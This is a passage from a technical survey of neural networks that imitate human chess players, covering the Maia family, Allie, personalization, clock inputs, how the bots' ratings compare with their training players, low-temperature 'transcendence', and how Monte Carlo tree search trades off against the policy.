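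These results suggest that weaker players don't simply make the same moves as stronger ones plus some random blunders. If they did, Maia 1900 would predict 1100-rated players about as well as Maia 1100 does, but it matched 46% of their moves, while Maia 1100 matched over 50%. Maia Chess also reports that when players made terrible blunders, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicted the exact blunder about 25% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess among 20 legal moves. Human mistakes therefore have some pattern, although some of the blunders Maia missed may really be random. Every network in the comparison tended to become less accurate as the human's move got worse. Tang and colleagues found the same decline in Maia-2, but it predicted bad moves better than Maia did over most of the range.

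### How much a rating changes the move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often two of the Maia networks chose the same move. Networks trained 200 rating points apart agreed in 77% to 79% of positions, and Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 agreed in 65%. The typical weak player and the typical strong player therefore make the same move in most positions. By the Elo formula, an 800-point advantage gives an expected score of 99%, so the minority of positions where their moves differ decides nearly every game between them.

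Even a third is probably too high, because separately trained networks sometimes disagree by chance. The corresponding figure within Maia-2, at most 22%, could be too low if the shared network understates real differences between players.

The Maia networks also had much in common with a strong engine. Maia 1900 agreed with Leela 3200 in 63% of positions, almost as often as with Maia 1100. On these figures, the stronger Maia networks aren't sharply separated from engines, although McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that the Maia networks predict moves from a distinct region. Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15, both far stronger than any Maia, agreed with each other in only 47% of positions.

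Where the rating does matter, the predicted move can switch clearly at a certain level. In an example from Maia Chess, White can push a pawn to b6, which attacks the queen but gives up most of White's advantage, or capture on a6, which opens the queenside decisively. The networks for 1100 to 1400 predicted the push, and those for 1500 to 1900 predicted the capture. A coach could use a pattern like this to tell a 1400-rated player what to learn next.

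Such patterns are less useful if the predictions jump back and forth between neighbouring ratings, which happens less with Maia-2 than with Maia. Maia-2 also more often produces a single switch from a wrong move to the right one, as in this example, but its lead over Maia is much larger in positions from weaker players' games. For players rated up to 1600, 22.6% of positions showed such a switch with Maia-2 and 13.3% with Maia. For players rated over 2000, the figures were 21.7% and 20.5%.

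Tang and colleagues wanted the design to encourage coherence without enforcing it, because real players might not improve evenly. For example, a player who has just learned about sacrifices may start to make unsound ones. An accurate network would have to predict a worse move at a higher rating in that case.

### Later networks on a common test

Accuracy figures from different projects are hard to compare because each project chose its own games. Zhang and colleagues assembled a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, with filters like those of the 2020 test. Monroe and colleagues later used the same set to test Maia-3. With this many positions, the margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points. None of the networks below used search.

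| Network | Earlier moves as input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | accounts differ | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, 5 million parameters, history removed | no | 54.0% |
| Maia-3, 5 million parameters | yes | 55.4% |
| Allie | yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, 23 million parameters | yes | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, 79 million parameters | yes | 57.1% |

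Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, the moves of each game as text and asked for the next one. It was more accurate than both Maia and Maia-2, though it wasn't designed for chess. Its training text may have included a great many chess games, and it had the earlier moves of each game to work from.

The largest Maia-3 is 5.1 points more accurate than Maia-2. The 5-million-parameter version without history is already 2.0 points ahead of Maia-2, which also uses only the current position and has more than four times as many parameters. Adding the seven previous positions raises accuracy by another 1.4 points, and increasing the network to 79 million parameters adds the remaining 1.7.

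Only part of the first 2.0 points is certain to come from the architecture. Geometric Attention Bias accounts for about 0.7 points. The rest may come as much from the training games as from the design, because Maia-2 learned from rapid games and is therefore at a disadvantage when tested on blitz games.

History mostly helps predict the moves of weak players, but a larger network improves accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones. At very high ratings, Maia-3 is up to five percentage points more accurate than Allie without search. For weak players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50% regardless of network size.

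Monroe and colleagues hypothesize that this pattern comes from two sources of error. In their account, weak players choose moves for simple reasons that even a small network can learn, but no network can overcome their inconsistency. Strong players are more consistent but have subtler reasons, so a better network still has something to learn. The hypothesis fits the pattern well. The 50% level is better understood as the limit for a predictor that receives only the position, the ratings and the recent moves. It can't be a fixed property of weak players, because history raised accuracy most for them.

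### Predicting one particular player

Players of equal rating may choose different moves partly because of lasting differences between them. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences by training copies of Maia 1900 further on the games of individual players. They did this for hundreds of players, many of whom had played more than 20,000 games on Lichess. Accuracy on each player's other games rose by more than four percentage points on average, although the researchers had expected players to be too similar for personal networks to do significantly better. Accuracy rose for both good moves and serious blunders. Maia Chess reports accuracy of up to 65% for some players.

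The choice of starting network made surprisingly little difference. After training on a 1500-rated player's own games, Maia 1500 and Maia 1900 gave similar results, even though Maia 1500 is better at predicting 1500-rated players without that training.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured accuracy mainly after the tenth ply to keep memorized openings from explaining the gain, since people repeat the same first moves hundreds of times. They also used the networks to identify players. Given one player's moves from 100 games, the networks could pick the right person from a pool of 400 in 98% of cases. This worked nearly as well with only the later parts of the games, where most positions were new. It also worked with the players' mistakes alone, which shows that players of similar strength make recognizably different mistakes.

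Few people have played enough games for this method. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that it improved accuracy only for players with about 5,000 games, which would take around 1,000 hours to play. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have reached that number. For players with 1,000 games, the personalized Maia was less accurate than the original. Their system, Maia4All, needs 20 games. It starts from Maia-2 and replaces the embedding for each rating band with one for each player.

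Training has two stages. The first adjusts the whole network and the embeddings of a selected group of players who have long records and cover all skill levels. This makes the network respond to differences between individuals, which Maia-2 did not need to do. In the second stage, another network finds the player in this group who most resembles the new player. Maia4All copies that player's embedding and adjusts only the copy, using the new player's 20 games. Twenty games usually contain fewer than a thousand of the player's moves, which may be enough to adjust one short list of numbers but not the network's millions of parameters.

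Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, whereas training Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games produced almost no improvement. The gain of 1.8 percentage points is less than half the gain McIlroy-Young and colleagues obtained, though they worked with different players and a different starting network. Knowing who is playing clearly raises the limit on accuracy, but even in the best cases, with thousands of games to learn from, a personalized network mispredicts about one move in three.

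### The clock

The standard test and the training of Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 all leave out moves made in a hurry. Victor Dziwniel and Tianxiang Lu included these moves in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two networks of Maia-3's 23-million-parameter design on bullet, blitz and rapid games. One network received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on recent moves, while the other received zeros in their place. The test set contained about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, 38% of them from bullet games.

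Giving the network clock information raised overall accuracy from 55.46% to 56.19%, a gain of 0.73 points. The gain was 0.58 points when players had more than half their time left and 2.45 points (from 56.61% to 59.05%) when they had less than 5% left. Three shorter training runs of each network showed the same pattern. The gain was also larger for stronger players, who may manage their time more systematically and so be easier to predict from the clock.

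Both networks predicted moves more accurately when players were in time trouble than when they had plenty of time, even though people play worse when rushed. This is probably because time trouble comes late in the game. Zhang and colleagues found that all the networks they compared became more accurate as a game went on, with a sharp jump near the end.

The two networks differed more clearly in quality of play than in accuracy, where the gap was two or three points. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both networks and used Stockfish to measure how many centipawns each move lost. Human moves lost 60 centipawns on average when players had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% left. With less than 5% left, the network with the clock lost 1.4 more than the humans, which is within the margin of error, while the network without the clock lost 14.9 less. The network without the clock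 was also slightly too weak when players had plenty of time, as one would expect of a policy that averages over hurried and unhurried players.

Positions in time trouble differ from other positions, so this alone does not prove that the clock caused the difference. Dziwniel and Lu therefore kept the positions the same and changed only the time inputs. When human players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, the network with the clock blundered on 11.4% of moves and the network without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock false inputs indicating plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. It had therefore learned to play worse when the clock was low. The result comes from one full training run of each network, but changing the inputs directly tests what the network uses.

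Dziwniel and Lu also trained a 79-million-parameter version and compared it with the released Maia-3 of that size. On blitz positions chosen by Maia-3's own rules, the new network scored 57.88% and Maia-3 scored 57.46%. On the full test set the scores were 56.79% and 55.45%, and in severe time trouble the gap grew to 4.9 points. Maia-3 had never trained on bullet games or rushed moves, so the comparison partly reflects differences in training data. Still, 4.3 of the 4.9 points disappeared when Dziwniel and Lu replaced the new network's time inputs with those of unrelated positions. A network can thus lead on the standard test and still play better than a human would in severe time trouble.

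### What top-move accuracy misses

Move-matching accuracy depends only on the policy's most probable move, so it does not measure calibration. A policy is well calibrated if, for example, people play the moves to which it assigns a 30% probability about 30% of the time. Calibration matters a great deal when moves are sampled from the policy, because every probability then affects the result. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes move accuracy for ignoring the natural variability of human decisions.

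Perplexity takes more of the policy into account. It is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain, so lower is better. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for Maia 1900, the best of the Maia networks they tested. This means Maia-2 typically gave the human's move a probability of about 25%, and Maia 1900 about 21%.

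Perplexity and accuracy can rank networks differently. For players rated up to 1600, Maia 1100 was more accurate than Maia 1900, by 51.5% to 48.5%, but its perplexity was worse, at 5.05 against 4.44. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity on different sets of positions, so the comparison is not exact. But it suggests that the network that most often predicts a weak player's move may still be worse at estimating how likely the alternatives are.

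The test also presents each position separately, always from a game between humans. In a real game, the network has to continue from positions that its own moves have produced, and small errors add up. If sampling moves added losing blunders on 1% of moves, beyond those a human would make, about a third of 40-move games would contain at least one extra blunder. This may be why people who played Allie often complained of blunders late in the game, even though its predictions are most accurate there. *Amadeus* (2026) describes a test closer to real play. It withholds all the games that a group of players played against one another, builds a network for each player from other games, and compares the games these networks play among themselves with the real ones.

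Playing like a person also involves thinking for a similar length of time and resigning in similar positions. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the human ones at 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human did and in 0.1% of the others. Including the clock as an input also improves predictions of thinking time. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. Dziwniel and Lu's network predicted 1.3 seconds with the clock and 3.1 without it, a delay that an opponent would soon notice if a bot repeated it every move.

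There is much less evidence on whether people find the play human. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess players to face Maia or Maia-2, and 41.2% asked for a rematch against Maia-2, compared with 40.3% against Maia. But people may want a rematch for reasons other than how human the play felt. In Zhang and colleagues' survey after games against Allie, some players wrote that it felt like facing a human, and others complained that it thought too long when only one move made sense. All of them knew they were playing a bot, which could have influenced either opinion. Zhang and colleagues propose a Turing test, in which players would not know whether their opponent was a person or a program. Dziwniel and Lu also leave a blinded study for later and caution that matching human moves and timing more closely may not make an opponent seem more real.

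## How strongly they play compared with the players they imitate

Some human-imitation networks play hundreds of rating points above the people they imitate, and others play hundreds of points below them, so a network that learns only from 1500-rated players may not play at about 1500. Move-matching accuracy isn't enough to establish a network's playing strength, because a network can predict most moves correctly and still lose games in the positions it gets wrong. Its strength also depends on the rule that turns its predictions into moves.

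### Which errors averaging removes

If a network perfectly imitates the players in a rating band, sampling moves from its predicted probabilities reproduces their mix of moves, including their mistakes. If it always plays the most probable move instead, it plays only their most popular move in each position, even when that move is only slightly more common than the next.

Suppose that in position A, 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six different errors, while in position B, 45% find the best move and 55% make the same tempting blunder. The players are right 42.5% of the time on average, and so is sampled play, which picks each move as often as they do. Greedy play, which always picks the most common move, is right in A and wrong in B, so it is right 50% of the time. It removes the scattered errors in A but raises the frequency of the shared blunder in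 B from 55% to 100%.

A network that finds the best move more often than its players can still play worse than they do, because some mistakes lose more than others. Suppose each error in A lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the blunder in B lowers it by 40. On average, the players lose 0.6 × 5 + 0.55 × 40 = 25 points over the two positions, while greedy play loses 40. If these two figures are swapped, the players lose about 27 points and greedy play loses 5. Greedy play therefore makes a network stronger than its players if their serious mistakes are mostly spread over different moves, and can make it weaker if those mistakes are mostly shared.

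A setting called the temperature, written τ, gives a range of options between sampled and greedy play. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_\tau(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1, the policy is unchanged. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most probable move approaches 1. The table shows how often a program would play the best move in the two positions.

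| Temperature | Position A | Position B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampled play) | 40% | 45% | 42.5% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 31% | 64% |
| close to 0 (greedy play) | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A temperature of 0.25 does better here than either extreme. The network then almost always plays a move with a clear lead, such as 40% against 10%, but still sometimes plays a less popular move in B, where the vote is close. The best temperature for a real network depends on how often its players' errors resemble A and how often they resemble B.

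Even if a network imitated players perfectly, moves sampled from it would not quite reproduce an average player's game. Each move is chosen as if by a different member of the rating band, so one might start an attack on the king and the next might try to trade queens. This inconsistency is a reason to expect sampled play to be somewhat weaker than the players' own, though ratings alone can't show how much of a difference it makes.

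### The ratings of the Maia bots

Three of the nine Maia networks play on Lichess as the bots maia1 (the 1100 network), maia5 (1500) and maia9 (1900). Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

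Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, agreed about the weakest networks but not about the strongest. They noticed that the networks improve much less from one rating band to the next than the players do. They judged that Maia 1900 is hundreds of points weaker than the 1900-rated players it imitates, except in bullet games. They based this on the bots' Lichess ratings and arranged no games against humans themselves.

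Later ratings support them. Lichess shows a bot's rating beside each of its current games, so the table has gaps where a bot was playing at other speeds.

| Bot | Trained on | Source and date | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | Lichess, 23 May 2024 | 1520 | | 1530 | 1576 |
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | Lichess, 29 May 2024 | | 1432 | 1513 | 1582 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | Lichess, 31 May 2024 | 1686 | 1498 | | |
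| maia5 | 1500–1599 | Lichess, 3 June 2024 | 1657 | | 1662 | |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | Lichess, 1 June 2024 | | | 1782 | |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | Lichess, 11 June 2024 | | 1644 | | |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | Lichess, 23 April 2026 | | 1686 | | |

In blitz, maia1 was rated about 280 points above the middle of its training band, maia5 about 50 points below and maia9 roughly 260 to 310 points below. In rapid, maia1 was about 370 points above, maia5 about 110 above and maia9 about 170 below. According to a user's undated post on Lichess, maia9 was rated 1728 in classical games, which would be about 220 points below the middle of its band.

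By the Elo formula, maia1 should score about 84% in blitz against a player from the middle of its own band, while maia9 should score 15% to 18% against a player from its band. The bots are also much closer to one another in strength than the players they imitate. In 2024, maia9 was rated 212 points above maia1 in blitz. A lead of that size implies a score of 77%, while an 800-point lead implies 99%. This fits the earlier finding that the 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move in 65% of positions.

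The networks' strength rises with that of the players they imitate, but only by about 25 to 35 rating points for every 100, so they don't simply play at the level of their training data. If strength changes linearly between the bots' ratings, a network would match its players at about 1500 in blitz and 1700 in rapid.

The comparison with the training bands is rough, partly because Maia's training games mix speeds that Lichess rates separately. A given rating indicates weaker play in rapid than in blitz, so maia5's higher rapid rating need not mean that it plays better in slower games. The opponents also choose to play a bot, and some may have learned its habits. If a bot always plays its most probable move, a person who has beaten it once can repeat the same moves and expect the same replies. Ratings fluctuate too, and maia9's blitz rating differed by 42 points between 2024 and 2026. These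 effects seem too small to explain gaps of nearly 300 points in opposite directions, and the narrow spread among the bots doesn't depend on the training bands.

The tests of Maia-2 and Maia-3 described earlier measured predictions and requests for rematches, not results against rated opponents. Maia Chess advertises a network that can target any rating from 600 to 2600, but this is the rating of the players whose moves the network predicts. Since maia9 plays far below its band, games would be needed to confirm that a setting of 2600 gives a playing strength of 2600.

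### When a network can outplay all of its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out conditions under which an imitator can become better than everyone it learned from. (Edwin Zhang led this group, which is not the one that built Allie.) They suppose that $k$ experts produce the training data, and that each expert $i$ has a policy $f_i$. "Expert" just means a source of data, so a 900-rated player counts as one. In every position, each expert is equally likely to supply the recorded move. A perfect imitator then learns the average policy:

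$$\bar f(m \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(m \mid s)$$

$R(f)$ is the average reward a policy $f$ earns over a set of test positions, where the reward could be the chance of winning after the move. Transcendence means that the network earns a higher average reward than the best single expert, which is harder than beating the average expert.

Sampled play can't pass this test. The reward of a mixture of policies is the same mixture of their rewards, so

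$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

and an average is never higher than its largest member. Lowering the temperature changes the policy and removes this limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that some low temperature gives transcendence, along with every temperature below it, exactly when greedy play beats the best expert. They describe low-temperature play as a majority vote, although strictly the winner needs only more votes than any other move.

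They then give two cases in which the vote succeeds. In one, a single expert picks a random legal move with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, he plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. Greedy play from a perfect imitator of this player finds the best move every time. This result depends on his errors being spread widely enough that no wrong move is more common than the best one. Greedy play would still be perfect if a tenth of his random choices went to one tempting capture instead, but it would choose the capture if a fifth did.

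In the other case, each expert plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random elsewhere. With five such specialists and 30 legal moves, the average policy gives the best move a probability of 1/5 + 4/150, or about 23%, and each wrong move about 3%. Greedy play again always chooses the best move, and it beats every specialist as long as the test includes at least two kinds of position.

A vote can find the best move even when every player's favourite move is wrong. Suppose every player chooses the best move 45% of the time and a blunder 55% of the time, but half the players make one blunder and the other half make a different one. The average policy gives 45% to the best move and 27.5% to each blunder, so greedy play chooses the best move. The only difference from position B is that the players there all make the same blunder.

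These proofs concern single decisions from a fixed set of positions, with unlimited training data. In a real game, each move changes which positions come next. Players also rarely face the same position after about move 15, so there are rarely several players' moves to count as votes. Zhang and colleagues examined the internal activations of their chess network and found that it placed related positions close together. They argue that this lets it combine the choices of players who faced similar positions, but this does not show that the combined vote is accurate.

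### The rating caps that ChessFormer exceeded

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers, called ChessFormer, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. (The *Chessformer* paper, which describes Maia-3, is separate work.) Each version was trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. ChessFormer reads and writes games as text, one character at a time. It isn't given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

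The researchers estimated ChessFormer's strength from 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. They had rated those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 on Lichess, based on several hundred games against the three Maia bots. If ChessFormer failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy play, the versions capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 version. Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The 1000 version learned only from the weakest players on Lichess, yet its rating approached that of an average player there. The version capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

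Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the gain came from. They took 100 games, averaging 38 moves each, that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the low temperature against Stockfish's lowest level. For each position, they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after every move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
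|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The low temperature added an average of 2.15 percentage points to the winning chances per move, which adds up to a lot over 38 moves. A small share of positions had relatively large gains, some of more than 5 points. This pattern would be expected from removing occasional blunders, since most moves offer little chance to go badly wrong.

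Part of the rise in rating at lower temperatures may come from fewer illegal moves. A network that writes moves character by character is more likely to produce illegal ones at a high temperature, and five failures lose the game. The Stockfish analysis suggests that better moves account for at least some of the improvement, but the rating alone doesn't separate the two effects. Writing one character at a time also makes the vote slightly different from the one in the theory. If four knight moves share 40% of the probability equally and one bishop move has 35%, greedy play starts with the letter for a knight and never reaches the bishop move, even though it is the most popular.

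The ratings also depend on a chain of comparisons between Lichess players and the Maia bots, the bots and Stockfish, and Stockfish and ChessFormer. An error in the bots' ratings would shift all the results. Overturning the result for the 1000 cap would take an error of several hundred points, but a much smaller one could change the conclusion for the 1500 cap.

### Why the diversity of the players mattered

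Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the training games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, so that averaging can recover play at around 1500. They think the errors that remain at 1500 follow a common pattern, so a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random errors added.

They measured diversity by how widely people's moves scatter in the same position. If $q(m)$ is the share of players who chose move $m$ and $n$ is the number of legal moves, the normalized entropy is

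$$H = \frac{-\sum_m q(m)\log_2 q(m)}{\log_2 n}$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally popular. With 30 legal moves, position A has an entropy of 0.51 and position B has 0.20. In samples of a million games per rating cap, average entropy fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, as expected from the explanation.

The measurement supports the explanation only weakly. It covers positions that occurred more than 100 times in each sample, about 3,000 per cap, and nearly all of them are openings and endgames. Entropy is also low whether players agree on a good move or a bad one. A position in which 90% of players find the best move and 10% make the same mistake has an entropy of 0.10, lower than position B, but greedy play picks the best move. Stronger players could therefore have lower entropy because more of them find good moves.

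Network size may also explain the pattern. Two of the three versions finished at about 1500 although their caps differed by 300 points, and the third got no higher than its own cap of 1500. A 50-million-parameter network that has to reconstruct the board from text may be unable to play better than that, whoever it learns from. Training larger networks on the same three sets of games would help to separate the explanations. With the 1500 cap, a larger network should pass the cap if size was the obstacle, but remain near it if the errors left at that level are mostly shared among the players.

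Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on diversity in a much simpler problem, where they could control the errors. Five artificial experts each sorted random points into ten classes using a slightly distorted copy of the correct rule. A network trained on their answers beat the best of them when the distortions differed widely and the temperature was low. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers on a reading test, though that experiment did not compare the models with the individual people who wrote their training text.

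### Learning from different people in different positions

The proof that sampled play can't beat the best expert assumes that all experts are equally likely to supply the move in every position. This isn't true of chess players, because they choose their openings. Someone who plays the French Defence every day knows its typical positions better than most, and also supplies many of the training examples from those positions.

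Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising, the removal of scattered errors. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be their expected rewards in a position, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the shares of the training examples in that position that come from each. Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

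$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

In words, each expert must tend to supply more of the examples where he is the better of the two. Half the left side is the amount by which sampled play beats the average of the two experts. Any positive amount is enough to beat both experts if they are equally good overall, but it may not be enough if one is much better.

Suppose Anna chooses the right move 60% of the time in the French and 40% in the Sicilian, and Boris does the reverse. Each is right half the time over both openings. If Anna supplies 90% of the French examples and Boris 90% of the Sicilian ones, a perfect imitator is right 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the time in each opening. It beats both of them overall while sampling its moves at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues tested the idea on artificial text, so their work doesn't show how large the effect is in chess.

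Researchers built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a partly false copy of it, and trained GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts produced. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right but the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly if it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. As in position A, the wrong answers were so scattered that a right answer given by only 20 experts in 100 was usually the most common.

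Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote can't correct. In the selection experiments, they made experts more likely to write about subjects they knew. With enough experts and a strong enough preference for familiar subjects, a network could reach high accuracy even though each expert knew only a small part of the material. A chess network could avoid some shared errors in the same way, if players who know the right move in a position reach it more often than players who don't.

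The remaining category Zhang and colleagues describe is skill generalization, in which a network combines facts that no single expert knows together. If one expert knows who governs a town and another knows where that person was born, the network would have to answer where the town's governor was born. A chess network might similarly combine how one group plays an opening with how another plays the endgame that follows. But calculating a new tactical combination takes more than joining two things already known, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their chess results show the removal of errors, not new abstract reasoning.

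### Rating settings beyond the data

Users could also seek stronger play from a network with a rating input by entering a rating above that of anyone in the training games. Zhang and colleagues mention a precedent outside chess, Decision Transformer, a network that learns sequences of actions together with the score they achieved. Given a target score higher than any in its training data, it could outperform the best recorded example. They consider this approach promising but could not try it with ChessFormer, which has no rating input.

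Whether such a request is even possible depends on the design. The original Maia has no rating input to change, and in Maia-2 entering 2400 or 3400 selects the same top category. Allie's formula for mixing its weak and strong embeddings can continue past the strong end at 3000. At 3500 it gives

$$\gamma = \frac{3000 - 3500}{2500} = -0.2, \qquad \mathbf{e}_{3500} = -0.2\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{weak}} + 1.2\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{strong}}$$

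which is a valid list of numbers, though no training example ever used it. Maia-3 reaches untrained settings without leaving its official scale, which runs to 5000. A setting of 2600 is 48% weak embedding and 52% strong. Going from there to 5000 covers the same distance along the line as going down to 200.

Training doesn't constrain how a network plays at rating settings above those in its data, so two networks could predict human moves equally well up to 2600 and play quite differently at 4000. If a higher rating makes a network give more weight to threats against the king, a still higher setting might increase that weight further and improve its play. The effect might also level off, or grow so large that it weakens play. For example, strong players make more sound sacrifices than weak ones, and a network could start sacrificing more often at these settings, even when the sacrifices are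 unsound.

Accuracy can't show which of these happens, because there are no players at that level whose moves the network could predict. The direct test would be to play matches against a fixed opponent, raising the rating setting in steps until the results stop improving. The test should also include settings within the range of the data, because Maia 1900 already plays well below the players it imitates. A network set to 2800 could therefore gain strength from the higher setting and still play worse than 2500-rated humans.

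### Why networks trained on strong players fall short

One possible cause of the shortfall is errors that strong players share. Strong players make fewer careless mistakes for averaging to remove, and greedy play repeats an error whenever it is the most common choice. Another possible cause is calculation, since Maia uses a single evaluation to predict a move that a 1900-rated player may have found by calculating several moves ahead. Maia's own odd moves may also lead to positions unlike any in its training games, where its predictions become less reliable.

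Shared errors alone seem unlikely to account for Maia 1900's shortfall of nearly 300 points in blitz. They weaken greedy play only where an error is more popular than the best move, so strong players would have to agree on serious errors quite often to produce a gap that large. Sampling moves at a temperature of 1 would test this, because a perfect imitator would then make shared errors only as often as the players do. If Maia 1900 still fell well short of them, imperfect imitation would have to be part of the cause.

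The evidence that the networks fall short because they don't calculate ahead is better, though indirect. Jacob and colleagues report that Maia 1900 matches the players it imitates only in bullet, where people have little time to calculate. They report a similar shortfall in Go, where networks trained on the games of top players had not passed the middle of the expert range on online servers. Adding search also makes Maia 1900 much stronger. But a bot that moves instantly has an advantage in bullet whatever the quality of its moves, because its opponents can run out of time. Search could also correct mistakes unrelated to the calculation humans do.

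Unfamiliar positions are the hardest cause of the difference in strength to measure, because the usual tests, including Dziwniel and Lu's comparison of centipawn losses, use only positions from human games. Repeating that comparison on positions from the network's own games, grouped by how many moves it had already played, would show whether it plays worse as its games diverge from the human games it learned from.

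## What happens to human likeness when search is added

Two groups added Monte Carlo tree search to the same Maia networks and got opposite results. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that 10 playouts per move lowered move-matching accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points and that more playouts made no difference, so they left search out of Maia. Jacob and colleagues later ran 50 playouts per move on Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900, and all three predicted human moves slightly better with search.

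Search could make Maia's play more human-like by supplying calculation that the network lacks, or less human-like by finding moves that weak players overlook. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how far the search can depart from the network's policy.

### How a playout chooses its moves

In every position $s$ along its path, a playout follows the move $m$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,m) + c_{\text{puct}}\;p(m \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,m)}$$

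Here $Q(s,m)$ is the average value that earlier playouts returned after move $m$, $p(m \mid s)$ is the move's policy probability, and $N(s,m)$ is the number of earlier playouts that chose it. The sum counts all earlier playouts through position $s$. The second term favours moves that are probable and seldom visited, and the prior weight $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much this term counts relative to the average value.

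Suppose a position has two legal moves, a capture with a policy probability of 0.6 and a quiet move with a probability of 0.4. After ten playouts, the capture has six visits and an average value of 0, and the quiet move has four visits and an average value of 0.2. With a prior weight of 1, the capture scores 0 + 0.6 × √10/7 = 0.27 and the quiet move scores 0.2 + 0.4 × √10/5 = 0.45, so the eleventh playout follows the quiet move. The search then applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, counting values from the opponent's side, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. If the network gives that position a value of 0.5 for the original player, the quiet move's average rises to (4 × 0.2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.26.

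With a prior weight of 10, the two scores before this playout would have been 2.71 and 2.73. The difference in value would hardly matter at that setting, and the visits would stay close to the policy's 60/40 split. At a prior weight near 0, almost every playout would go to the quiet move.

After the last playout, the most visited move is the prediction. When the network is Maia, its policy steers the search, for both players, towards moves that people in the rating band tend to choose. Its value estimates how such people fare from the position at the end of each line. The search therefore favours moves that work well in games between people of that level.

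### Search as a compromise with the policy

The formula began as a rule of thumb. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it has a simple interpretation. As playouts accumulate, the share of visits each move receives approaches the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_m Q(m)\,\pi(m) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi), \qquad \lambda = c_{\text{puct}}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n+N}$$

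where $N$ is the number of playouts and $n$ is the number of legal moves. The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from $\pi$. The second subtracts a penalty for leaving the policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi) = \sum_m p(m)\log\frac{p(m)}{\pi(m)}$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ grows with the prior weight. Once playouts far outnumber legal moves, it is roughly $c_{\text{puct}}/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many playouts halve it.

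In one version of the paper by Jacob and colleagues, this formula has a plus sign before the penalty and a weight that grows with √N. Both must be mistakes. A plus sign would reward the search for moving away from the policy, yet the same paper explains that a very high prior weight reproduces the policy.

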